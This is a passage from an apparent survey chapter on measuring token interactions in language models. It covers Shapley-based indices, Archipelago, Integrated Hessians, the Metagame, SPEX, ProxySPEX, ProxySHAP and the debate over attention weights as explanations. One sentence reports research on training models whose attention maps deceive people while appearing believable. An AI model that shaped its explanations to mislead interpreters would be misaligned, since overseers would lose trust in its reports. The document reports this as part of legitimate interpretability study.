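m({i}) − Σ 2(t − 2) · m(T) / (t(t + 1)), summed over groups T of three or more tokens that include i

No sentence has a negative effect on this model. The −12 corrects for the large pair scores and is not evidence that a sentence counts against the answer. The correction improves some predictions but worsens others. With three sentences visible, the true output is 0, Faith-Shap predicts 3 · 18 − 3 · 12 = 18, and Shapley-Taylor predicts 30. With one sentence visible, Shapley-Taylor correctly predicts 0 and Faith-Shap predicts −12.

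### Scores for whole groups

Two words can have a positive interaction even if both lower a review's score. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower the score by 2 alone, but together lower it by 3. Their interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 = 1, because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, argue that such a number is a poor attribution, since readers expect two negative words to have a negative score. They propose separating the test for whether tokens interact from the score that the group receives.

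Their method, Archipelago, tests each pair in only two contexts, one with all the other tokens visible and one with all of them hidden. It squares the two values of Δᵢⱼ and averages them. It then merges the pairs that share a token, and gives each resulting group G the score

v(G) − v(∅)

where v(∅) is the output with everything hidden. "Bad" and "awful" get −3, "never" and "fails" get 2, and the four sentences form one group with a score of 60. The number of runs grows with the square of the text's length rather than exponentially.

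The group score is easy to interpret, but it includes the words' independent effects. Two words that each lower the output by 1 would score −2 as a group even if they didn't interact, so only the first step provides evidence of interaction. Merging can also make groups too large, because if A interacts with B and B with C, all three end up together. A long enough chain of such links would put the whole text into one group. Users can limit this by deciding how many groups to keep. *H-Sets*, a paper on image classifiers, keeps five when it uses Archipelago for comparison (*H-Sets*, 2026).

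Testing only two contexts can also miss interactions when a document contains redundant evidence. Suppose the answer requires sentence D together with either sentence C or both A and B. Archipelago finds no interaction between A and B, because C makes them unnecessary when everything else is visible, and D is missing when everything else is hidden. Yet A and B interact strongly when D is visible and C is hidden. Tsang and colleagues assume that large interactions do not occur in such mixed contexts, because masked tokens carry no meaning. But masking C matters here because it removes alternative evidence.

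Archipelago can merge tokens from anywhere in a text, whereas older hierarchical methods based on contextual decomposition join only neighbouring words and phrases. That restriction keeps the search small, since a text of n words has only n(n + 1)/2 contiguous phrases. But in the long version of the "never fails" sentence, the shortest phrase containing both words has 171 pairs, and a high score for the phrase does not show which pair produced it. The problem is worse for the four sentences, because the shortest passage containing them all may be most of the document.

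*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) compares methods on six formal properties and lists contextual decomposition as having none of them. One of the six, implementation invariance, requires a method to give the same scores to two networks that compute the same function. Every index based only on v has this property. It is desirable for predicting behaviour, but an index that has it can't distinguish two models that reach identical outputs by different steps.

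### Interactions from derivatives

Derivatives measure the effect of changes much smaller than masking a token. The first derivative of the output f with respect to an input xᵢ is its slope, and the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ measures how that slope changes as xⱼ changes. When the changes to both inputs are small, dividing Δᵢⱼ by the sizes of the two changes approximates the second derivative. The table of all second derivatives is called the Hessian.

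A derivative at a single point can be misleading if the output has levelled off there. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the slope over its whole path from the baseline b to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) extends this to pairs with Integrated Hessians, which treats the attribution IGᵢ as a function of the input and applies Integrated Gradients to it again. Jumelet and Zuidema describe the result as the contribution of one token to the contribution of another. A sum over many small steps approximates the integrals, and 50 to 300 steps are usually enough, according to slides from the research group QData (2020).

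The method fails on networks built from the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and both inputs move from −1 to 1. The output is 2 if both have moved and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 2. But the slope in each input is 0 wherever x₁ + x₂ is negative and 1 wherever it is positive, so the second derivatives are 0 in both regions. The whole interaction comes from the boundary between them, x₁ + x₂ = 0, where the second derivative does not exist.

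The usual remedy is to replace ReLU with a smooth function such as SoftPlus, log(1 + eˣ), before computing the derivatives. The scores then come from a slightly different network, so one should check that its outputs still match the original's. The problem is less severe for transformers, because the softmax in attention is smooth and many models, including BERT, use a smooth activation function in their MLPs.

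### How methods divide the same interaction

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, compare methods on a function simple enough to work out by hand:

f = x₁ + x₁ · x₂²

With x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, the output is 2 + 18 = 20. The 2 comes from x₁ alone, and x₂ has no effect on its own. The 18 is an interaction because it disappears if either input is 0.

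A method with one score per input has to divide the 18 between x₁ and x₂. The Shapley value gives half to each, for totals of 11 and 9. Integrated Gradients gives one third to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, for totals of 8 and 12, because x₂ is squared and so has a steeper slope. Neither division is more correct, since the interaction needs both inputs.

Integrated Hessians divides these scores again in the same proportions. The score of 12 for x₂ comes entirely from the interaction, but the second step assigns 4 of it to x₁ and 8 to x₂ itself. The method therefore reports an individual effect of 8 for x₂, which has no effect on its own. It also reports an individual effect of 4 for x₁ when it should be 2, because it counts part of the interaction as x₁'s own effect.

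The leak arises because the second step varies x₂ along with x₁, and the interaction shrinks when either does. The same happens with any serial method, which applies an attribution method to its own output. For example, applying the Shapley value twice gives x₂ an individual effect of 4.5. The QData slides call the individual term an input's main effect after subtracting its interactions with all the others. The subtraction is correct, since 12 − 4 = 8, but the result isn't a main effect.

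### Directed interactions

Baniecki and colleagues propose a way to divide attributions without this leak, which they call the Metagame. It starts with any attribution method that one can run on masked inputs. To explain the attribution of token i, they keep i visible, mask different sets of the other tokens, and recompute the attribution each time. This defines a new function

νᵢ(S) = the attribution of i when only i and the tokens in S are visible

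The meta-attribution from j to i is the Shapley value of j for this function:

φ(j → i) = Σ [νᵢ(S ∪ {j}) − νᵢ(S)] / ((n − 1) · C(n − 2, |S|))

The sum covers all sets S that include neither i nor j. It measures how much j's presence changes i's attribution on average. The individual effect φ(i → i) is νᵢ(∅), the attribution of i when it is the only visible token.

In the running example, the Shapley value of "never" is −1 when "fails" is masked and 1 when it is visible. The score of 1 therefore combines an individual effect of −1 with an interaction of 2 between "never" and "fails". The same holds with the words exchanged.

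These parts add up to the original score, −1 + 2 = 1, and the efficiency theorem states that they always do:

φᵢ = φ(i → i) + Σ φ(j → i), summed over all other tokens j

The proof uses the fact that Shapley values add up to the difference between the function's value with all its tokens visible and with none visible. Here, that difference is the full attribution of i minus i's individual effect.

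A second theorem links the Metagame to the older indices. If the underlying attribution is the Shapley value, φ(j → i) and φ(i → j) are each half of the Shapley-Taylor score for the pair. This is why the two scores of 2 in the example add up to 4. The Shapley version therefore contains no information about direction. The two scores can differ only with another underlying attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients.

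The table shows how each method divides the output of 20 for x₁ + x₁ · x₂². Gradient × input, in the last row, multiplies each input by the slope at that point.

| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | x₂ → x₁ | x₁ → x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value applied twice | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Integrated Hessians | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Shapley-Taylor, halved by direction | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
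| Metagame with Shapley value | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| Metagame with Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Metagame with gradient × input | 2 | 0 | 18 | 36 | 56 |

All three Metagame versions recover the individual effects of 2 and 0. But with gradient × input, the parts add up to 56, although the output is 20. The efficiency theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the parts add up to the attributions the Metagame divides, which are 20 and 36 here. It doesn't guarantee that those attributions match the model.

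This limitation also affects the method's use on transformers. Baniecki and colleagues trained a very small one, with one layer, one attention head and 760 parameters, to add and subtract integers from −9 to 9. It solved unseen problems almost perfectly. They also trained it on masked inputs, so that it predicts the average answer over the possible values of the hidden tokens. We can therefore work out what a good explanation should contain. In a problem that subtracts −5, knowing only the minus sign doesn't change the expected answer, because the second number is equally likely to be positive or negative. Knowing only the −5 doesn't change it either, because the operation could be addition. Together they raise the expected answer by 5, so the two tokens have an interaction of about 5 and individual effects of about 0.

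Integrated Hessians found this interaction but also gave the minus sign an individual effect. The Metagame with Shapley values attributed almost all of the score for −5 to its interaction with the minus sign. AttnLRP, which traces the output backwards through the network's layers, gave the two tokens scores of opposite sign, with −4.94 for the minus sign. According to the Metagame applied to AttnLRP, the minus sign raises the score of −5 by 5.38, while −5 lowers the minus sign's score by 1.95.

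This shows how each of AttnLRP's puzzling scores depends on the other token, which makes the scores easier to understand but does not make them correct. The two directed effects add up to 3.43 rather than 5, and the minus sign still has a negative score in a problem where it helps to raise the answer. AttnLRP uses the network's internal workings, unlike scores based only on masked outputs, but the Metagame does not test whether AttnLRP describes those workings accurately.

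The evidence from larger models is mostly illustrative. Baniecki and colleagues applied the combination to Gemma 3, an open-weight language model from Google, with prompts such as "Is this recipe suitable for a vegan guest?" One of the strongest interactions was between "is" and "vegan", which are separated by five words. In a radiology report, "embolism" raised the attribution of "pulmonary", while "pulmonary" lowered that of "embolism". The researchers also measured how many human-labelled interactions the method recovered, which is evidence of plausibility. They call this analysis a qualitative showcase and say a rigorous comparison would need to measure faithfulness.

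### What changes with the baseline

The interaction depends on the baseline, even when the function and the input stay the same. The numbers so far for x₁ + x₁ · x₂² assumed a baseline of 0, which gave an interaction of 18. With a baseline of 1 for both inputs, the interaction is 20 − 4 − 10 + 2 = 8. With a baseline of 0 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, it is 0, because −3 and 3 have the same square, so replacing 3 with −3 doesn't change the output.

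Text raises the same problem, and there is no obvious zero. Jumelet and Zuidema distinguish two ways of replacing a hidden word with words from a corpus. The interventional approach they describe draws the replacement without regard to the rest of the sentence. The observational approach draws words that are likely given what remains visible. For "Her acting never … to impress", it would often choose "fails" or "ceases", and the sentence would keep its positive meaning. Suppose the score with "fails" hidden were then 2 instead of −1, and the other three scores stayed the same. The interaction would fall from 4 to

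2 − 2 − (−1) + 0 = 1

Researchers disagree about which baseline is right. Some argue from the theory of causality that removing a word should break its connection with the rest of the text, and that a replacement chosen to fit the context restores that connection. Others worry that random replacements make the input unfamiliar to the model. The interventional baseline measures what "fails" contributes to the sentence, while the observational baseline measures what it contributes beyond what the other words already imply. An interaction score therefore depends on the index and baseline as well as the model, and scores that differ in either are not directly comparable.

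## How can interactions be found among hundreds or thousands of tokens?

The formulas above need the model's output for a large number of masks. A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ of them, which is 64 for the six-word sentence but about 10³⁰¹ for a text of 1,000 words. Limiting the search to groups of d tokens helps, but there are still about

nᵈ / d!

such groups. With 1,000 words, that means roughly 166 million groups of three and 8 trillion groups of five. Some methods list every candidate and fit a score to each. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, such methods could handle groups of four in texts of up to 15 words, groups of three up to 31 words, and pairs up to 63. For anything longer, we need a reason to skip most of the candidates.

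### Does distance rule out most pairs?

The simplest shortcut would be to consider only tokens that are close together. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured how interactions change with distance in two older models. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the preceding ones, while BERT predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides. The researchers cut sentences to 50 tokens and replaced one token, another token, or both with a padding token. They then approximated the Shapley-Taylor index by

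‖p − p₋ᵢ − p₋ⱼ + p₋ᵢⱼ‖ / ‖p‖

where p is the list of probabilities the model gives to every possible token, the subscripts show which tokens are missing, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. This is the same subtraction as for "never" and "fails", but it covers all the outputs at once and has no sign.

In both models, the average interaction weakened steadily as the two tokens moved apart, and fell sharply as the pair moved away from the token to be predicted. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat distant context more like an unordered bag of words. But the formula divides the interaction by the size of the whole output, not by the two tokens' separate effects. If distant tokens have less effect on the output, their interactions will shrink too, even if interactions make up the same share of that effect. The result shows that distant interactions are weaker on average, but not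 that the models combine distant tokens more additively.

Interaction strength varies with grammar as well as distance. Singhvi and colleagues counted the grammatical links between two words, such as the link from a verb to its subject, and compared pairs that were the same distance apart in the text. Wherever they found a statistically significant correlation, words with fewer links between them interacted more strongly. The effect was larger in BERT, especially for words far apart. Words in the same idiom, such as "break a leg", also tended to interact more than average. In BERT this held at all distances, but in GPT-2 it appeared mainly at longer ones. The abstract of an earlier version, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, describes the idiom effect as stronger in models like GPT-2, so it is unclear which type of model shows the stronger effect.

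The answer to a question that requires two documents may depend on sentences thousands of words apart, so an average over Wikipedia sentences is a poor reason to ignore distant pairs in other tasks. The methods below therefore ignore position and use other regularities to find interactions.

### Measuring how well a surrogate predicts

All three methods replace the model with a surrogate f̂ and read the interactions from it, so they need a measure of how closely the surrogate matches the model. The papers on SPEX and ProxySPEX use R², which they call faithfulness:

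R² = 1 − Σ (f̂(S) − v(S))² / Σ (v(S) − v̄)²

Both sums cover all masks, and v̄ is the model's average output over them. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always predicts v̄ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

For "never" and "fails", the average output is 0 and the denominator is 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The table compares two additive surrogates.

| Visible words of the pair | Output | Best additive fit | Shapley values as a surrogate |
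|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "never" | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| "fails" | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 4 | 8 |
| R² | | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The best additive fit, which uses one score per word and a constant, is wrong by 1 in every row, so its R² is 1 − 4/6 = 1/3. The Shapley surrogate starts from the output with both words hidden and adds each visible word's score of 1. It is exact for the full sentence and the empty one but wrong by 2 in the other two rows, so its R² is 1 − 8/6 = −1/3. The two surrogates have the same word scores and differ only in the constant. A negative R² for SHAP therefore means that the Shapley values predict the output badly over all masks. They are not meant for that prediction, so a negative R² does not mean that they were computed incorrectly.

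For long texts, researchers estimate R² on masks they did not use to fit the surrogate. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 test masks for each text. Each mask shows or hides every token at random, so R² measures behavioural faithfulness when about half of the text is missing.

### Sparsity, low order and hierarchy

The search becomes feasible if most of the Fourier coefficients described earlier are close to zero (sparsity) and the large ones belong to small groups of tokens (low order). Kang and colleagues report that most of the groups they found had fewer than five tokens. For film reviews of 128 to 255 words, their surrogates used 114 coefficients on average, fewer than there were words, and reached an R² of 0.82. For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, they used 82 coefficients and reached 0.71. A few coefficients can therefore predict much of the output, but the remaining ones may not be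 negligible, because the method can only report those it finds.

Butler and colleagues also found that when a group has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. They call this hierarchy. To measure it, they list the groups with the k largest coefficients. For each group, they remove each token in turn and check whether the remaining group is also on the list. A group's score is the fraction of these checks that succeed. Suppose the list contains the empty group, "never", "fails", and the pair "never" and "acting". The first three groups score 1 (the empty group does so by convention). The pair scores 1/2 because "never" is on the list but "acting" is not, so the average is 7/8. In 20 examples from sentiment analysis and image captioning, the average stayed above 80% for lists of various lengths.

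This test used DistilBERT and CLIP, which scores how well captions match images. Neither generates text, so the evidence for hierarchy in large generative models is more indirect.

A model can also be perfectly hierarchical by this measure even though only the full group of sentences has any effect. This is true of the model that needs four sentences, whose Fourier coefficients are all equally large. A pair with a large Fourier coefficient may therefore matter only as part of a larger group, and one has to convert the coefficients to Möbius terms to find out.

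### SPEX

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) chooses its masks so that each run of the model gives information about many groups at once. It starts with eight random masks and combines them in all 256 ways. A token is visible in a combined mask if an odd number of the masks being combined show it. SPEX runs the model on each combination and applies the Fourier transform to the outputs.

This gives 256 numbers instead of 2ⁿ, and each is the sum of many coefficients, a mixing that engineers call aliasing. Each group's coefficient goes into only one of these sums, determined by whether each of the eight starting masks shows an odd or even number of the group's tokens. If only a few coefficients are large, many of the sums will contain just one large coefficient, plus others close to zero.

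SPEX must then work out which group the large coefficient belongs to. Suppose a sum consists almost entirely of the coefficient of 1 for "never" and "fails". SPEX applies a shift by flipping the same tokens in all 256 masks, so that hidden tokens become visible and visible ones hidden. Flipping "never" changes the sum from 1 to −1, because it changes whether an odd or even number of the pair's words is visible. Flipping "acting", which is not in the pair, leaves the sum at 1. Flipping each token in turn would identify the group, but a text of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 shifts.

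A BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications, reduces this number. It specifies which tokens to flip together so that every group of up to five tokens produces a different pattern of signs. For 1,000 tokens, 55 shifts are enough, and a standard decoding algorithm identifies the group from the signs. The small coefficients in the sum can make some signs wrong. Decoding is certain to succeed if the number of wrong signs plus the number of tokens in the group is at most five, so it is certain for a pair with up to three wrong signs, but for a group of five only if every sign is right. SPEX also tries changing the least certain signs, which recovers some more groups.

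A sum with two large coefficients usually can't be decoded in this way. SPEX therefore uses three independent sets of starting masks. Two groups that share a sum in one set will probably be in different sums in another. Once SPEX has identified a group, it subtracts the group's coefficient from the sums that contain it in all three sets. Some of those sums may then have only one large coefficient left, which SPEX can decode. This exchange between sums and coefficients, called message passing, continues until no new groups appear.

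For a text of 1,000 tokens, the total is

3 sets × 256 masks × 56 versions (unshifted and 55 shifts) = 43,008 runs

For 100 tokens it is 31,488. The cost grows only slowly with length, but it is high from the start.

### What SPEX found in long texts

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. DistilBERT judged the sentiment of 160 film reviews. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model, answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires information from several Wikipedia articles, and 100 from DROP, which requires operations such as counting or adding up facts in a passage. They masked whole sentences in HotpotQA and single words in the other two tasks. The table gives R² for some length groups. The last column shows the best fit with scores for single tokens and pairs, where the researchers could compute it.

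| Task and length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Tokens and all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
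| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | |

SPEX beat LIME in every row, but its advantage was smaller in long texts than in short ones, falling from 0.49 to 0.10 in HotpotQA. For medium-length HotpotQA examples, listing every pair worked slightly better than SPEX. SPEX is therefore mainly useful when there are too many pairs to list. Even then, its surrogates leave over a third of the variation unexplained in the longer question-answering texts, so its list of interactions is probably incomplete.

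HotpotQA also includes human labels for the sentences needed for each answer. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method, computed the share of marked sentences in each interaction, and averaged the results. An interaction among three sentences, two of them marked, would score 2/3. Whatever the number of masks, SPEX did better than two methods that list all groups of up to three sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-sentence interaction was exactly the three that people had marked. The average is a looser test than an exact match, since a method can score well by repeatedly finding some of the necessary sentences without ever finding them all together. Agreement with people is also evidence of plausibility, as discussed earlier.

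A stronger test used an altered version of the trolley problem in which the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether it is true that one should not pull it, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP ranked the two occurrences of "trolley" as the largest contributors to the error. SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overlearned the original dilemma.

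In a follow-up, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) replaced these words with synonyms. Changing "trolley" to "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but changing all four words almost eliminated the errors. This is better evidence than a fit to masked text, because the edited problem is ordinary English and the surrogate was not fitted to the new words. It still doesn't prove that all four words are needed, which would also require replacing "pulling" and "lever" alone and checking that the errors remain.

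The interactions depend on the model as well as the text. Llama-3.2-3B did almost as badly on the same problem, answering correctly 11.8% of the time, but Kang and colleagues found different interactions. One was among the words "you haven't yet", in a final sentence about not having stretched before pulling the lever. That sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever, yet removing it raised the model's accuracy to 20.8%.

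### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX replaces the coded masks with random ones and relies on hierarchy to find the interactions. It runs the model on these masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. A decision tree checks one token at a time, such as whether "never" is visible and then whether "fails" is, and gives a prediction at the end of each path. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones. A path that checks three tokens can represent an interaction among all three.

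The Fourier coefficients follow exactly from the trees, starting at the ends of the paths and working back. At a question about token i, let L(S) be the coefficient of group S in the branch where i is hidden, and R(S) the coefficient in the branch where it is visible. The combined tree has

F(S) = (L(S) + R(S)) / 2

F(S with i added) = (L(S) − R(S)) / 2

Suppose a tree splits on "never" first and reproduces the four invented scores. In the branch where "never" is hidden, the outputs are 0 and −1, so the constant is −0.5 and the coefficient of "fails" is 0.5. In the other branch, the outputs are −1 and 2, so the constant is 0.5 and the coefficient is −1.5. The pair's coefficient is half the difference between the two coefficients of "fails", (0.5 − (−1.5)) / 2 = 1, as before.

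ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients and can refit them to the model's outputs. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients predicted as well as the full set from the trees. They tested the method on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images. They used Llama models for the question-answering tasks. The main text lists versions with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix lists one with 3 billion.

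The ProxySPEX experiments used between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n model runs for a text with n inputs, or about 7,000 to 28,000 runs for 400 words. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a purely additive surrogate. On the sentiment and captioning tasks, it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, but was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP. SPEX was competitive with the additive surrogate only at the larger numbers of runs, so with fewer runs it may offer no benefit over that surrogate.

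Trees can miss interactions because they split on one word at a time. Suppose the output is 1 when neither or both of two words are visible and −1 when only one is. Each word alone makes no difference on average, so splitting on either one first brings no improvement, and the tree may never find the pair. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial function made of ten random groups of five inputs, without any of their subsets. Boosted trees predicted it poorly even though it was very sparse. SPEX does not need the smaller groups to be present, so it is the more natural choice when such patterns are expected.

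### ProxySHAP

When ProxySPEX is used to compute a particular index, such as the Shapley interaction index, errors arise because it discards some of the trees' coefficients and because the trees differ from the model. ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, addresses both problems.

It computes the index directly from the ends of the paths, called leaves. A mask reaches a leaf if it shows every token that the path requires to be visible and hides every token that the path requires to be hidden. Each leaf adds its prediction, multiplied by a weight, to the interaction score of a group of tokens. The weight depends only on how many tokens the path requires to be visible, how many it requires to be hidden, how many tokens are in the group, and how many of those must be hidden. Leaves whose paths don't involve every token in the group contribute nothing.

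For "never" and "fails", the weights are 1 for the leaves where both words or neither word is visible and −1 for the other two. The score is 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, as expected. The calculation for one group takes time proportional to the size of the trees, whereas the number of Fourier coefficients can grow as 4ᵈ for a tree with d questions on a path. Thies and colleagues measured speed-ups from about 2 to more than 10,000 times, except for some very shallow trees.

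These scores are exact for the trees but not for the model. Because interaction indices are linear, we can write

index of the model = index of the trees + index of (model − trees)

ProxySHAP estimates the last term, the residual correction, by comparing the model's output with the trees' prediction for each mask it has already run. Every mask contributes to the estimate for every group, with a positive or negative sign depending on whether it hides an even or odd number of the group's tokens. Running all 2ⁿ masks would make the corrected score exact.

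With fewer masks, the correction may add more error than it removes. For an interaction among k ≥ 2 tokens, estimated from m independent random masks, the variance of such an estimate is at most of the order of

M² · nᵏ⁻¹ / m

where M is the largest value of the function being estimated, here the gap between model and trees. With 1,000 tokens and 10,000 masks, the factor nᵏ⁻¹/m is 0.1 for pairs but 100 for groups of three. Ignoring constants, the typical error for groups of three could then be ten times the largest gap between the model and the trees. The theorem does not strictly cover ProxySHAP, which uses the same masks to train the trees and to correct them, but experiments show a similar pattern. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when m is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹.

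Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP usually came closer to the exact indices than ProxySPEX and other methods. This comparison measures how accurately a method computes the chosen index, not how well the index describes the model, as R² does. There is also little evidence about long texts, since the only dataset consisting purely of text has 14 inputs per example. The datasets with over 1,000 inputs are tables, and the models explained on them are tree-based, which may favour a tree-based method. In a test on CLIP with about 60 to 72 image patches and words, ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX, but the correction took about ten times as long without improving the result.

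### When the interactions are not sparse

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the model's output is not sparse. Each set of masks yields only 256 sums, so if hundreds of coefficients are large, most sums will contain several of them. Decoding will then find few groups to subtract, and the message passing will stop early.

A simple rule can cause this. Suppose an answer requires ten sentences, so the output is 60 when all ten are visible and 0 otherwise. This rule is a single Möbius term, but it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally large Fourier coefficients, more than the 768 sums in all three sets. Of these coefficients, 386 belong to groups of more than five sentences, which the code is not designed to identify.

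Such a failure often, but not always, produces a low R² on new masks. If the example also contained five other sentences, each of which raised the output by 4 on its own, a surrogate that included only those five would reach an R² of 0.85. This is because a random mask keeps all ten required sentences only once in 1,024 times, so their interaction accounts for just 3.5 of the total variance of 23.5. For the full text, the surrogate would predict about 20 when the model's output is 80. Comparing these two numbers exposes the error without further runs, because the model's output for the full text is the one being explained.

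## Do attention weights and backward tracing show which distant tokens mattered?

SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs to find the interactions in one long text. Attention weights, which also seem to link distant tokens, are available from a single run. For example, the final position might give most of its weight to "never". In 2019, researchers debated whether a high weight on a token shows that the token decided the output, but most of their evidence came from networks simpler than transformers.

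### The dispute over attention

Most of these models used a recurrent network, such as an LSTM, which processes the words in order and produces one vector for each. An attention layer then averaged the vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two things that should be true if attention explains a model's predictions. First, attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance. On film reviews, the weights' rank correlation (where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) averaged 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.3 with the effect of deleting each word. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, both figures were near 0.1. Second, different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. But they could often find very different weights that changed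 the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed the same.

They suspect that the recurrent network is responsible because it mixes the words before applying attention, so the vector at "was" may already contain information about "waste". When they used a network that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

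In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set individual attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and reran only the final layer. In their models with attention over sentences, the decision stayed the same in 84% to 90% of texts whether they removed the most attended sentence or a random one. A likely reason is that several sentences may each be enough to identify a topic, so they also removed items one after another until the decision changed. In ten of 16 models, ordering the items by gradient required fewer removals than ordering them by attention for over half of the texts. Ordering by attention still required fewer removals than a random order, and they call attention a noisy predictor of importance.

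Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. In their own tests, some tasks hardly needed attention. On a news task, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.964 to just 0.960, so attention weights could explain little about the model's performance on that task.

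They then passed the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On hospital notes about diabetes, this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. They also trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. These models' weights were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace, and they were usually less useful to the simple network than the LSTM's original weights. They scored 0.503 on the diabetes notes, but matched the original weights on notes about anaemia.

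These results are compatible because attention weights can identify words that are useful for a task without showing which words a particular output depended on. The weights can also mislead people. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes a way to train models to put little attention on a chosen set of words, and people found the resulting attention maps believable.

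### What a weight leaves out

Transformers mix words too, in every layer, so a late attention weight on "was" has the same ambiguity. A weight also gives no information about what the head moves. Suppose a head at the final position gives 60% of its weight to "film" and 40% to "superb". At full weight, the value from "film" would raise the positive logit by 0.5 and the value from "superb" by 3. The actual contributions are then

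film: 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3

superb: 0.4 · 3 = 1.2

so the word with less attention contributes four times as much.

An extreme case is the attention sink, typically a marker at the start of the text that receives much attention but has a value vector close to zero. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) compared two ways of dividing credit in GPT-2. When they used attention weights alone, the first position ranked highest on 32% of prompts in one set. When they also considered what each position added to the output, it ranked highest on none of them.

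Attention weights also don't show how much a head changes the residual stream or what later layers do with that change. The residual stream keeps the vector already at the position, so a token with a large weight may change that vector only slightly. Later layers can then amplify, reverse or cancel whatever the head adds.

Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, deals with the residual stream and with multiple layers. It averages the heads in each layer into one table of weights A, then averages that table with the identity matrix I, which stands for each position keeping its own vector. Multiplying the tables of all L layers gives the share of each input token in each final position:

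rollout = ½(A_L + I) · … · ½(A₁ + I)

Suppose the comma gives "never" a weight of 0.6 in the first layer, and the final word gives the comma a weight of 0.5 in the second. Rollout halves both weights, so this route adds 0.3 · 0.25 = 0.075 to the share of "never". Rollout can therefore trace information through intermediate positions. But it leaves out values and MLPs, always counts the residual stream as half, and gives the same scores regardless of which output is being explained.

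### Passing relevance through the layers

ALTI, from Javier Ferrando and colleagues in 2022, replaces attention weights with a measure of what each token contributes. It writes the vector y that leaves an attention step as a sum of parts, one for each position, including the part that the residual stream carries. A part z receives the score

max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. After rescaling the scores to sum to one, ALTI combines the layers in the same way as rollout. The name stands for "Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions", but the scores measure how much one position contributes to another. They are not interactions in the sense of a joint effect.

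Suppose y = (3, 1) is the sum of (4, 2) and (−1, −1). The first part scores 4 − 2 = 2. The second would score 4 − 6 = −2, which the formula raises to 0. A token that offsets the others' contributions therefore gets the same score as one that contributes nothing.

Information flow routes use the same measure but work backwards from the prediction, keeping only the strongest links between components. Their token scores are never negative either, and Chen and colleagues note that the scores do not depend on the token being explained. The scores therefore cannot show why a model preferred one name to another.

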